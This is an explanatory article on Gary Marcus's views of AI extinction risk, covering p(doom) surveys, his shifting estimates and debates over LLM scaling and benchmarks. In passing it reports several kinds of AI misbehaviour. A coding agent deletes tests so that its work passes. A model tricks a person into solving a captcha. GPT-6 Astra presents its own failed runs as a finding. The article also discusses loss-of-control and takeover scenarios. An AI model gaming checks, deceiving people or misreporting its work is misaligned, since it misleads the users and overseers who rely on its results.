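# Gary Marcus on AI and human extinction, and how to judge a risk claim apart from who makes it

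## What is an existential-risk claim about AI, and who is Gary Marcus?

Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) say it may kill every human being. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of the technology behind today's chatbots, thinks these warnings greatly overstate the danger of extinction. He also thinks AI is dangerous and that governments regulate it badly.

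The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and publicly accused the labs of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). On 10 September, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told readers they need not worry about that scenario, while insisting that AI already does harm and carries many real risks. In October he warned on Fox Business that AI would cost lives and that self-regulation was not enough, according to Moriarty (2026) in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

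Much of the public reaction was about the speakers. Many people took Hubinger's post for fear marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. But whether the person giving a warning has something to gain is a separate question from whether the warning is true, and it is hard to judge whether a warning is true without knowing what it claims.

### The vocabulary

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that developers train to predict text. LLMs power chatbots such as ChatGPT and "agents", which use tools. An agent fixing a bug, for example, will open the files, change the code and run the tests. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI as flexible and reliable as a human across most mental tasks. One AGI could keep a firm's accounts, plan a clinical trial and learn an unfamiliar card game without anybody rebuilding it for each task. People define AGI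 differently, and surveys need a more precise definition. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". That is a higher bar because it includes physical work, such as wiring a house.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. It would be as far ahead of people in science, persuasion and military planning as chess engines are in chess. A chess engine is not itself a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. If a user tells a coding agent to make a program pass its tests and the agent deletes the tests, that is a small failure of alignment. Hubinger worries about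 a large failure, and wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

Extinction means the death of every human being. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, including permanent loss of control to AI. If eight billion people lived comfortably under machines they could never overrule or switch off, that would be an existential catastrophe even though nobody had died. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, points out that extinction would take events that have either been very improbable historically or never happened at all, which makes any estimate deeply uncertain.

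Marcus prefers to talk about catastrophe, which he defines as something much smaller than extinction. In his 2023 essay *p(doom)*, he set the threshold at an incident that kills about one percent of the population or more, which today would be some 80 million people. By his figures, Covid killed about one person in a thousand, a tenth of that threshold. His example of how AI might cause a catastrophe involves no superintelligence. Criminals betting on a stock market crash use AI to shut down the American power grid and internet, the United States wrongly blames Russia, and the conflict escalates into a war.

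P(doom) is a person's probability that AI will cause extinction or something comparable. The term began as half-joking shorthand among insiders; Marcus recalls a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area where the icebreaker was to give your name and your p(doom). He takes it to mean human extinction within, say, a hundred years. Others define it differently, and people repeat the numbers without the definitions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, at 46% among estimates it introduces as extinction risk, though it later warns that the definition of "doom" varies. Christiano's figure was for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and his figure for the deaths themselves was about 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which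 is vaguer still. His number is higher than Hubinger's "over 10%", but Hubinger was talking about everyone dying within ten years, so nobody can tell from the two numbers which man is more worried.

The people who offer such figures do not claim much precision for them either. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives one is "really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Marcus also said in 2023 that nobody could calculate p(doom) well, but he did not think this was a reason to relax, because a danger can be deadly even if people cannot measure it.

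### Four claims in one sentence

"AI might kill us all" can mean at least four things, and evidence against one of them often leaves the others standing.

An existential-risk claim about AI can be a claim about timing. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the full title of Marcus's reply includes the year 2030. Someone can reject the date and still take the risk of extinction seriously. Marcus does not believe machines are trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon", but he thinks superintelligence will presumably exist eventually.

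It can also be a claim that today's LLMs in particular would be enough if they were made larger and given more tools. There is little dispute about the systems already in use. Axios cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that they cannot cause humanity to lose control. It is less clear how long that will remain true. Axios also describes the past year's gains in autonomy, hacking ability and speeding up AI research as breathtaking.

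The claim may instead concern a future AI whose date and design are unspecified. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, made a conditional claim of this kind: if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". Someone certain that LLMs are a dead end could accept that claim without contradiction.

Finally, a warning can be about losing control without extinction. In his next sentence, Christiano said that in that case "most people could die", not that everyone would. Proof that a few thousand humans would always survive on remote islands would disprove a prediction of extinction but not Christiano's warning.

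A little probability shows how the claims about timing and about future AI fit together. Marcus writes p(doom | superintelligence) for the probability of doom given that superintelligence exists. Let S stand for "somebody builds a superintelligence within the period in question". Then

p(doom) = p(doom | S) × p(S) + p(doom | not S) × p(not S)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two people both think doom is 40% likely if superintelligence arrives within the decade and negligible if it does not. One thinks it has a 10% chance of arriving by then, the other 80%. Their values of p(doom) are then 4% and 32%, although they agree about how dangerous a superintelligence would be. Debating whether it would turn on its makers would not narrow the gap, because they disagree only about when it will arrive.

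Marcus objects that people debating AI risk often forget the second half of the formula. He wrote in 2023 that AI risk is not the same as superintelligence risk. He was more worried about the overuse of mediocre AI, for instance by militaries that let LLMs run their strategy, than about a machine clever enough to catch its own errors.

### What AI researchers have said

The best-known public warning is the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released in May 2023. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of similar scale (Brookings, *Are AI existential risks real*). Hundreds of people signed, including Hinton, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, so people with very different estimates of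 p(doom) could sign it.

Most writers take their numbers from Grace and colleagues, who in October 2023 surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked three versions of the extinction question, each to a different group of respondents.

| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
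| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

People usually quote the figures in the bottom row. The mean is nearly three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers; at least half said 5% or less. Neither number is for extinction alone, since the question also included permanent disempowerment.

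The medians in the table are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause an outcome as bad as extinction, so it cannot be likelier than all the ways together, yet the researchers who were asked the narrower question gave a median twice as high. No individual contradicted himself, because each saw only one version, but the difference shows how rough these figures are. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and Grace and colleagues caution that expertise in AI does not make someone an expert in forecasting. Still, depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to such an outcome, so the worry was not confined to a fringe or to people on the payroll of a few companies.

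All of this is now three years old, a long time in AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods mentions another round in 2024, with results "coming soon", but *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still uses the 2023 answers as its human comparison. It reports the answers of 241 LLMs to the same question. Their median was 10%, and their answers clustered far more tightly than the humans' had. These shouldn't be counted as 241 independent opinions, because such models learned from much of the same human writing.

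A newer panel of human experts answered a different question. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record at prediction) gave their estimates in May and June 2026. They considered a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the people alive. That is ten times Marcus's threshold but still well short of extinction. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and at 2% if it is slow. These estimates cannot simply replace the ones from 2023, because the older survey included AI takeover without mass death but excluded the death of a billion people if civilization later recovered.

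The panel thought smaller harms were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. On this evidence, Marcus's view that AI will cause deaths is typical among experts.

### Gary Marcus

Marcus was born in Baltimore in 1970 and earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under the psychologist Steven Pinker. His early research was on children who say "goed" and "breaked". Adults do not say "breaked", so children probably do not learn it by imitation. One explanation is that they have learned a rule, add "-ed" to a verb, and apply it too widely. The rival explanation is that a neural network, a system of simple connected units that adjusts the strength of its connections as it processes examples, could produce the same mistakes without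 an explicit rule. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus argued that a theory of the mind needs both neural networks and the manipulation of symbols.

He has applied the same position to AI. LLMs are very large neural networks that store information across billions of numerical connections. In a symbolic system, by contrast, a programmer can write a rule such as "if A is B's parent, then B is A's child", and the system will apply it to any two names, including ones it has never processed before. Marcus wants systems that combine the two approaches. Hendrix quotes him in *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*: "No single AI approach will ever be enough on its own."

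Gary Marcus is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. He founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in December 2016. He then directed Uber's AI work until March 2017. In 2019 he co-founded a robotics company, Robust.AI, with the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He wrote *Rebooting AI* (2019) with Ernest Davis, and in *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) he calls for public pressure to regulate the industry. He also publishes a newsletter, *Marcus on AI*.

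In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That May he sat beside Altman and testified at the Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI oversight. The program notes to Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025) highlight this appearance. Marcus argued for a national or international agency to govern AI, an idea Altman also supported, according to a news agency report on TerraDaily.

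Marcus, like Hubinger and Amodei, has a stake in this argument. He has built a reputation on the view that LLMs are not enough, he sells books about what is wrong with the industry, and he favors a rival approach that would gain if investors lost faith in the current one. In his July 2025 essay *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he put his p(doom), which has changed over the years, at "maybe 3%" and said he was interested in working on alignment himself, "given the right funding". Whether such stakes are evidence about who is right is a separate question.

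## What has Marcus said about extinction from AI since 2014?

Since 2014, Gary Marcus has generally said that AI probably won't wipe out humanity, and won't do so soon. His estimate of the odds has changed more than that general view has, and so has his patience with people who disagree.

### "Many decades off"

In late 2014, the cosmologist Stephen Hawking suggested that AI might threaten the human species, and Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing it was like "summoning the demon". Marcus replied that December in the Wall Street Journal with *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet*. He granted that Hawking and Musk had a point but thought the danger they feared was still many decades off.

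In the meantime, he worried about how much control people were handing to automated systems. He thought trading software and self-driving cars could do enormous damage if nobody checked them rigorously. He wanted more money for program verification, which means proving mathematically that software does what its designers specified, and laws on the use of automation in particular risky settings.

Marcus thought superintelligence was far away. Computers could balance checkbooks and land airplanes, he wrote, but they could not pick up a new video game as a teenager can. Electronic Design's *Maybe it is time to fear the robots* (2014) reported this and added that DeepMind researchers had already demonstrated software that mastered Pong, Breakout and Enduro. Those were old games, so the example did not quite refute him, but it showed that computers were getting closer to the ability he said they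 lacked.

Marcus never thought the gap between human and machine thinking was permanent. In *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon* (2015), he wrote, "Carbon isn't magical, and I suspect silicon will do just fine." He therefore can't dismiss extinction warnings by saying that a machine can never really think, and his disagreement is mostly about dates and methods. He also didn't think a distant danger should be ignored. According to the program notes to EconTalk's *Gary Marcus on the Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (2014), he proposed stricter programming standards to make software mistakes less likely to become catastrophic if advanced AI arrived.

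### Mediocre AI

In March 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CBS that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. Marcus amplified the remark on Twitter with a thought experiment about a 1% risk, and the same week he signed the pause letter. This surprised people who knew him as a critic of AI hype, and some wondered whether he had changed his mind. One colleague asked whether the letter would "create unjustified fears of imminent AGI".

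In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, Marcus answered that his beliefs had not changed. He still thought LLMs had little to do with AGI. He did not expect machines to start rapidly improving themselves in the near future, which he thought was what Hinton and Musk feared. He instead feared what he called "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that huge numbers of people use and companies connect to everything else.

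Marcus's reason is that intelligence is often the wrong thing to measure. How much damage an agent can do depends heavily on its power, which often depends on what it has access to. An idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. By early 2023, LLMs had spread beyond the laboratory. Criminals had heard of them, and developers were giving them access to the outside world. Adept.AI had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software. OpenAI had reported that a model tricked a person into solving a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out.

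Marcus then described a scenario in which terrorists use LLMs for propaganda and planning, and their attacks lead to a nuclear war or the release of a pathogen worse than Covid. Many people die, though humanity survives. He said nobody had any idea how likely this was, and that the 1% in his tweet had only been a thought experiment, "but it's not 0%".

He also advised other critics not to attack people for worrying about the "wrong risks", writing that this "isn't helping anybody; there's enough risk to go around". When a Google researcher asked him to rank AI against other threats, he replied that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer and doctors should still work on sepsis. He thought society should treat LLMs as a dress rehearsal for later systems that might be harder to control, so work on present and future risks belonged together.

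### "Overblown", and a defense of the doomers

People most often describe Marcus's view of extinction risk as "overblown", a word that comes from a June 2023 interview with the news agency AFP. The headline, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (Jammot, 2023), is blunter than the article, in which Jammot writes that the existential threats "may currently be" overblown. Marcus said he was not personally that concerned about extinction, "at least for now, because the scenarios are not that concrete". He was bothered instead that companies were building systems they could not control very well, which created many risks, "maybe not literally existential" (Taipei Times, 2023). He had not signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, and Jammot reports that he asked why people who believed in such a risk were working on AI at all.

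In June 2023, Marcus complained that extinction scenarios were vague. In his essay *p(doom)*, written that year after the Senate hearing in May, he mostly attacked the people who dismissed them. He put the chance of humans going extinct any time soon at neither 0% nor 100%, said he could not construct a realistic scenario for it, and then asked, "But who cares what I think?"

Marcus argued that his inability to think of a way for machines to kill everyone did not show that there was none. Some people once could not imagine heavier-than-air flight, and others could not imagine nuclear weapons. He was also unpersuaded by the complaint that the scenarios sound like science fiction, since Arthur C. Clarke wrote about orbiting satellites well before there were thousands of them.

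He was hardest on Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had argued that people need not fear domination by AI because humans would always set its agenda. Marcus called this argument circular because LeCun had assumed that somebody could build what everybody wants, a brilliant assistant with no wish to dominate. In a footnote, Marcus made a similar complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. He said Yudkowsky's claim that it would do so by default was also a large assumption, "a possibility but not demonstrably a default".

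In the same essay, Marcus explained why a rough number is worth having. He quoted Aryeh Englander, a University of Maryland graduate student writing a dissertation on the subject, on how p(doom) affects decisions. Someone who puts it very low may see no reason to slow AI down on that account, while someone who puts it high will accept real sacrifices. Marcus thought the risk deserved precautions but was not high or close enough to justify bombing data centers. He compared the ridicule of "doomers" to that faced by people who warned about the climate in the 1970s. He wrote that "there is no solid argument that the number is zero", though some of the arguments made by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom might well be weak.

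### From "vanishingly unlikely" to 3%

In May 2025 Marcus debated Liron Shapira, the host of the podcast Doom Debates. The podcast billed the debate as Shapira's p(doom) of about 50% against Marcus's of less than 1%. By his own later account, Marcus argued that humans are genetically diverse, spread over the whole planet and remarkably resourceful, so AI might kill some of them but hardly all. He thought AI was unlikely to become malicious any time soon. He worried more about malicious people, but thought that even someone who made a biological weapon at home would probably be stopped far short of causing extinction. He considered catastrophe likely but outright doom "vanishingly unlikely".

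Two months later his estimate was "maybe 3%", because of a bad week at xAI, Musk's AI company, which unveiled its model Grok 4 on 9 July. At the launch Musk said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Grok sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering a question, including one about pizza. It was also producing antisemitic abuse, praise of Hitler and sexually violent text, which the company struggled for days to stop. Marcus took xAI's explanation as a sign that a few tiny changes could have huge effects that nobody at the company had predicted. He inferred that xAI aligned its models mainly by trial and error.

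Marcus also cited an Anthropic employee's complaint that xAI had ignored the safety conventions other developers follow, and concluded that xAI had either skipped the usual checks before release or done them badly. No law required these checks. While he was drafting the essay, the Washington Post reported that the US Defense Department had begun using Grok.

All this led him to write a list of what it might take "to really screw up the planet". Only two of its eleven items describe the AI, which would have massive power but need not be very smart, and which its makers would control poorly. The other nine describe a person with worldwide reach, devoted followers, leverage over governments, a taste for risk and at least a reckless indifference to humanity. Marcus thought Musk fitted this description. He wrote that Grok itself was "a long way from AGI".

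Marcus therefore raised the part of his p(doom) that doesn't involve superintelligence, and not because he believed superintelligence had come closer. As in 2023, the concern is mediocre AI, this time in the hands of one very powerful man. The argument reasonably depends on Musk's character because it is a prediction about what he might do. Using his character to decide whether his own warnings about AI are true would be a different kind of argument.

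Marcus's 3% estimate has less support than the worry behind it. He never explained how a reckless magnate with a badly controlled AI would get from terrible damage to human extinction, and he repeated his old reasons for thinking that humans would survive. If, to invent a figure, there were a 10% chance of somebody like Musk releasing such a system, the release would have to kill everyone one time in five to add two percentage points to p(doom). That is a high rate for someone who had written in 2023 that even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Marcus ends the essay by warning of an AI that causes "significant harm to the world", a phrase Sam Altman had used at the Senate hearing, which is a much weaker outcome than extinction. He also gave no time span. The 3% is best read as a sign of how alarmed he was that week. He was "still betting on Team Human" and thought his estimate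 was lower than most people in the industry would give.

### After the book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and Marcus reviewed it for the Times Literary Supplement. The physicist Max Tegmark had called it the most important book of the decade, while the New York Times had likened it to Scientology. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, Marcus placed the truth "somewhere in between" and advised, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." He thought the book's argument was flawed but took its details seriously.

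Marcus was still fairly mild on 9 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation thread appeared. *Two dire warnings* (2026) is mostly about the mathematician Terence Tao's worries over what AI was doing to mathematics, and Marcus added Coxon at the end because the thread had just come in. He disagreed with Coxon about timing, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon, and wished the thread had said more about current harms. But he found Coxon's account of how people think inside OpenAI and Anthropic "disconcerting (and plausible)".

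Marcus was much angrier in the next day's post, whose subtitle refers to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". He first defended Coxon, whom people were smearing as a Democratic operative without real evidence. He then criticized "so-called Doomers" in general. He doubted that they "have any clue what they are doing" when they try to change the world, and he blamed a decade of their warnings for making the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. He said he had "never, ever" seen any of them explain with nuance how a superintelligence would annihilate humanity.

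Since then he has gone back to his usual subjects. Moriarty reported that in his Fox Business interview in October, Marcus called the White House's safety frameworks insufficient. On 20 November, news broke that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Two days later, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". He added that it did not mean AGI had arrived, because Alpöge had needed to guide the work for months. It reminded him of Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, a wonderful feat that did not carry over to much else.

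### What moved and what stayed put

Marcus has never thought that AI was likely to wipe out humanity soon. In 2014 he thought the threat was many decades away. In 2023 he was unworried "at least for now", and in September 2026 he doubted that machines would try to take over "anytime soon". None of these phrases gives a date, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong, short of the event itself. The 2026 post is firmer, because in it he rejects a specific prediction, extinction by 2030.

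He has just as consistently expected serious harm short of extinction and asked governments to act, though he now asks for more. In 2014 he wanted laws for a few dangerous applications. In his 2024 book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, he called for "checks and balances" on the industry, in a line that the Publishers Weekly review quotes. In the July 2025 essay he asks for liability, auditing, malpractice standards and international treaties.

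Marcus's tone toward people who warn of extinction from AI has changed most. He raised his estimate of the danger in 2025, yet in 2026 he was harsher toward them than before. In 2023 he had said that criticizing others for picking the wrong risks helped nobody, but by 2026 he was doing it himself. In September 2026 he listed the pause letter, which he had signed, among the publicity coups he held against the "Doomers".

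In 2023 Marcus gave little weight to his own failure to imagine an extinction scenario, on the grounds that imagination is a poor guide to technology, but in 2026 he counted it heavily against people who warn of extinction that they had not supplied a convincing one. The change is partly defensible, because his earlier point was about technology fifty or a hundred years away, where nobody can fill in the details, while Coxon was talking about the end of the decade. A forecast of extinction within about four years ought to come with some account of how it would happen. But Marcus also extended his criticism to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument does not depend on 2030, and his 2023 warning about imagination still applies to that criticism.

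He is entitled to change his mind about his allies, and in 2026 he explained that he had done so because their warnings had backfired. An inconsistency between two essays can't settle whether AI is likely to kill everyone. That question requires looking at the four claims he now makes. The first three are about whether the warnings are true. The fourth is about their effects, and it could be right even if AI were on course to kill everyone.

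1. AI capable of overpowering humanity is not coming soon, and LLMs are not enough to produce it.
2. Machines are not trying to take over and are unlikely to start any time soon. Reckless or malicious people using unreliable AI are the greater danger.
3. Killing every human being would be extremely hard even for a superintelligence, and nobody has given a convincing account of how it would happen.
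4. Constant talk of extinction has made matters worse, because it draws attention away from harms AI is already doing and helps the leading AI companies gain money and power.

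## Are large language models too limited to be dangerous on that scale?

Gary Marcus's claim that AI capable of overpowering humanity is not coming soon depends on his view that large language models (LLMs), the technology inside today's chatbots, have a defect that more money and bigger computers will not remove. If he is right, a company could spend a trillion dollars on LLMs and still not have a machine that could take over the world. Events in 2026 cast doubt on some parts of this view and fit others better.

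### The argument in four steps

1. LLMs have no reliable model of the world, so they make things up and fail on unfamiliar cases.
2. Making them bigger will not cure this.
3. LLMs will therefore not become superintelligent.
4. Extinction caused by a superintelligence is therefore not near.

A model of the world, in this sense, is a running record of what exists and how it behaves. Someone reading a detective novel, for example, keeps track of who is dead and who knows about the will. Marcus thinks that learning to predict text gives an LLM only a patchy substitute for such a record. The substitute works while a situation resembles the training text. When it doesn't, the LLM still writes fluently but may contradict what it has already written, for example by having a dead character answer the telephone. At a conference in December 2025, Marcus complained that developers tell LLMs not to hallucinate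 (invent facts) and "they hallucinate anyway", according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. He considers flaws like this part of the technology and doesn't expect them to go away.

The first two steps are empirical. Anybody can test whether current systems fail on unfamiliar cases, and bigger models could prove the second step wrong. Step 3 also assumes that a superintelligence could not have this defect, which is reasonable, because by definition it has few large gaps. Step 4 does not follow from the first three, because even if LLMs alone will never be superintelligent, somebody might soon build a superintelligence another way, for instance by joining an LLM to other kinds of software.

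### Mathematics and hacking

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test models. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

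Those problems have known answers, so a skeptic could suspect that the model's training text contained something similar. Open problems are a better test of step 1. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Marcus notes that Alpöge guided the work for months, which is a fair point about how independently Claude can work. But step 1 is about unfamiliar cases, and Claude could not have copied this proof from its training text, because mathematicians had been trying to find one since 1859 without success.

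Unlike mathematics, hacking is harmful in itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that the model tries to break into. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke through in every completed run without human help, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must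 reassess their resilience now.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Even so, the models found routes that the range's builders had not put there. A system that could only repeat familiar patterns should have struggled to find them.

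### Ordinary office work

Epoch AI has also tested models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. These results fit Marcus's view much better. Epoch graded six models by the standard it applies to employees, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into the hardened network every time, averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher. Models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

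A score of 65% is not close to passing. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, an October account of an earlier round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work. One of their examples fits Marcus's diagnosis well. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too small a text budget, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the other models could do, whereas a competent junior researcher would probably have asked why so many answers were blank.

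These weaknesses are shrinking, though. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent can complete a real freelance project, from architecture to video editing, at least as well as a paid professional. When the index first appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the best agent succeeded on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though it still failed at more than four projects in five.

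AI's abilities are also uneven within technical fields. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

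Step 1 therefore needs rewording. LLMs no longer usually fail on unfamiliar cases, since they have settled questions that no human could. They are still unreliable, especially when a task calls for judgment and nobody has specified exactly what counts as a good answer.

### Did scaling stall?

In November 2026, OpenAI published data that bear directly on step 2, which is about scale. Developers first "pretrain" an LLM by having it predict enormous amounts of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text outside its training data, so lower is better. A second stage, reinforcement learning, trains the model to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on the second stage, which makes it a fairly clean measure of the part of the technology that Marcus says has hit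 its limits.

OpenAI gave figures for 13 models, all tested on its internal computer code. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity, a standard way of expressing loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the probability a model typically gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before that month and about 17% a year afterward.

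The flat part of the curve supports Marcus. Fortune's list of his articles, *Gary Marcus*, includes a February 2025 essay in which he called the failure of "pure scaling" to produce AGI the most underreported story in AI. OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from the later stage of training and from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

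But AI as a whole kept improving in those years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's general index of AI ability began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. Someone who heard in February 2025 that scaling had failed and concluded that AI was about to level off would have been badly wrong.

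The steep part of the curve is harder for Marcus to explain, but it covers less than a year. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. In early December, METR researchers noted that two broad indices of AI ability show no matching break, and suggested that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

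gw (2026) gives a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. gw says OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of saved-up research at once. If so, there is no new era of faster progress, and the plateau Marcus pointed to came from one company's engineering trouble rather than a limit of the method. Neither explanation helps step 2 much, because pretraining improved once OpenAI got it working again. Marcus can still say that better text prediction has not produced reliability, and Epoch's office tests support him on that.

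### How Marcus's forecasts have fared

Marcus has made more checkable forecasts than most critics of AI, and he has offered to bet on several. The table shows how six of his forecasts stood in early December 2026.

| Date | Marcus's position | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | OpenAI will lose its lead; price wars will keep profits low | Largely right |
| April 2024 | AI will not be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 | Right |
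| December 2024 | AI will do fewer than 8 of 10 listed tasks by the end of 2027 | Open |
| February 2025 | Pure scaling has failed to produce AGI | Right as worded, but progress sped up |
| Reply to a July 2025 forecast | Eric Schmidt's prediction about AI in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | Wrong |
| September 2026 | AI will not be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027 | Open |

Marcus graded the first of these himself in November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026). He wrote that prices had fallen, competition had grown and profits remained elusive, but he admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. He could have added that customers kept paying. Todd notes that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026. The industry's profitability affects the danger only indirectly, since a company can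 build something harmful before it goes bankrupt.

Two forecasts in the table were replies to Elon Musk, whom Marcus has repeatedly challenged to bets. In June 2022 he and the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa offered to bet Musk $500,000 that his prediction about AGI was wrong, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (2022). In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million, and the investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising it to $10 million, as Marcus describes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. The deadline passed and Marcus was right. On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital "at a superhuman level" by the end of 2027, and Marcus offered to bet another $1 million. According to Marcus (2026) in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Musk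 never replied to either million-dollar offer. Marcus deserves some credit for being right about Musk's dates, but Musk is an easy opponent, since even a forecaster who expected very fast progress could have taken Marcus's side in 2024.

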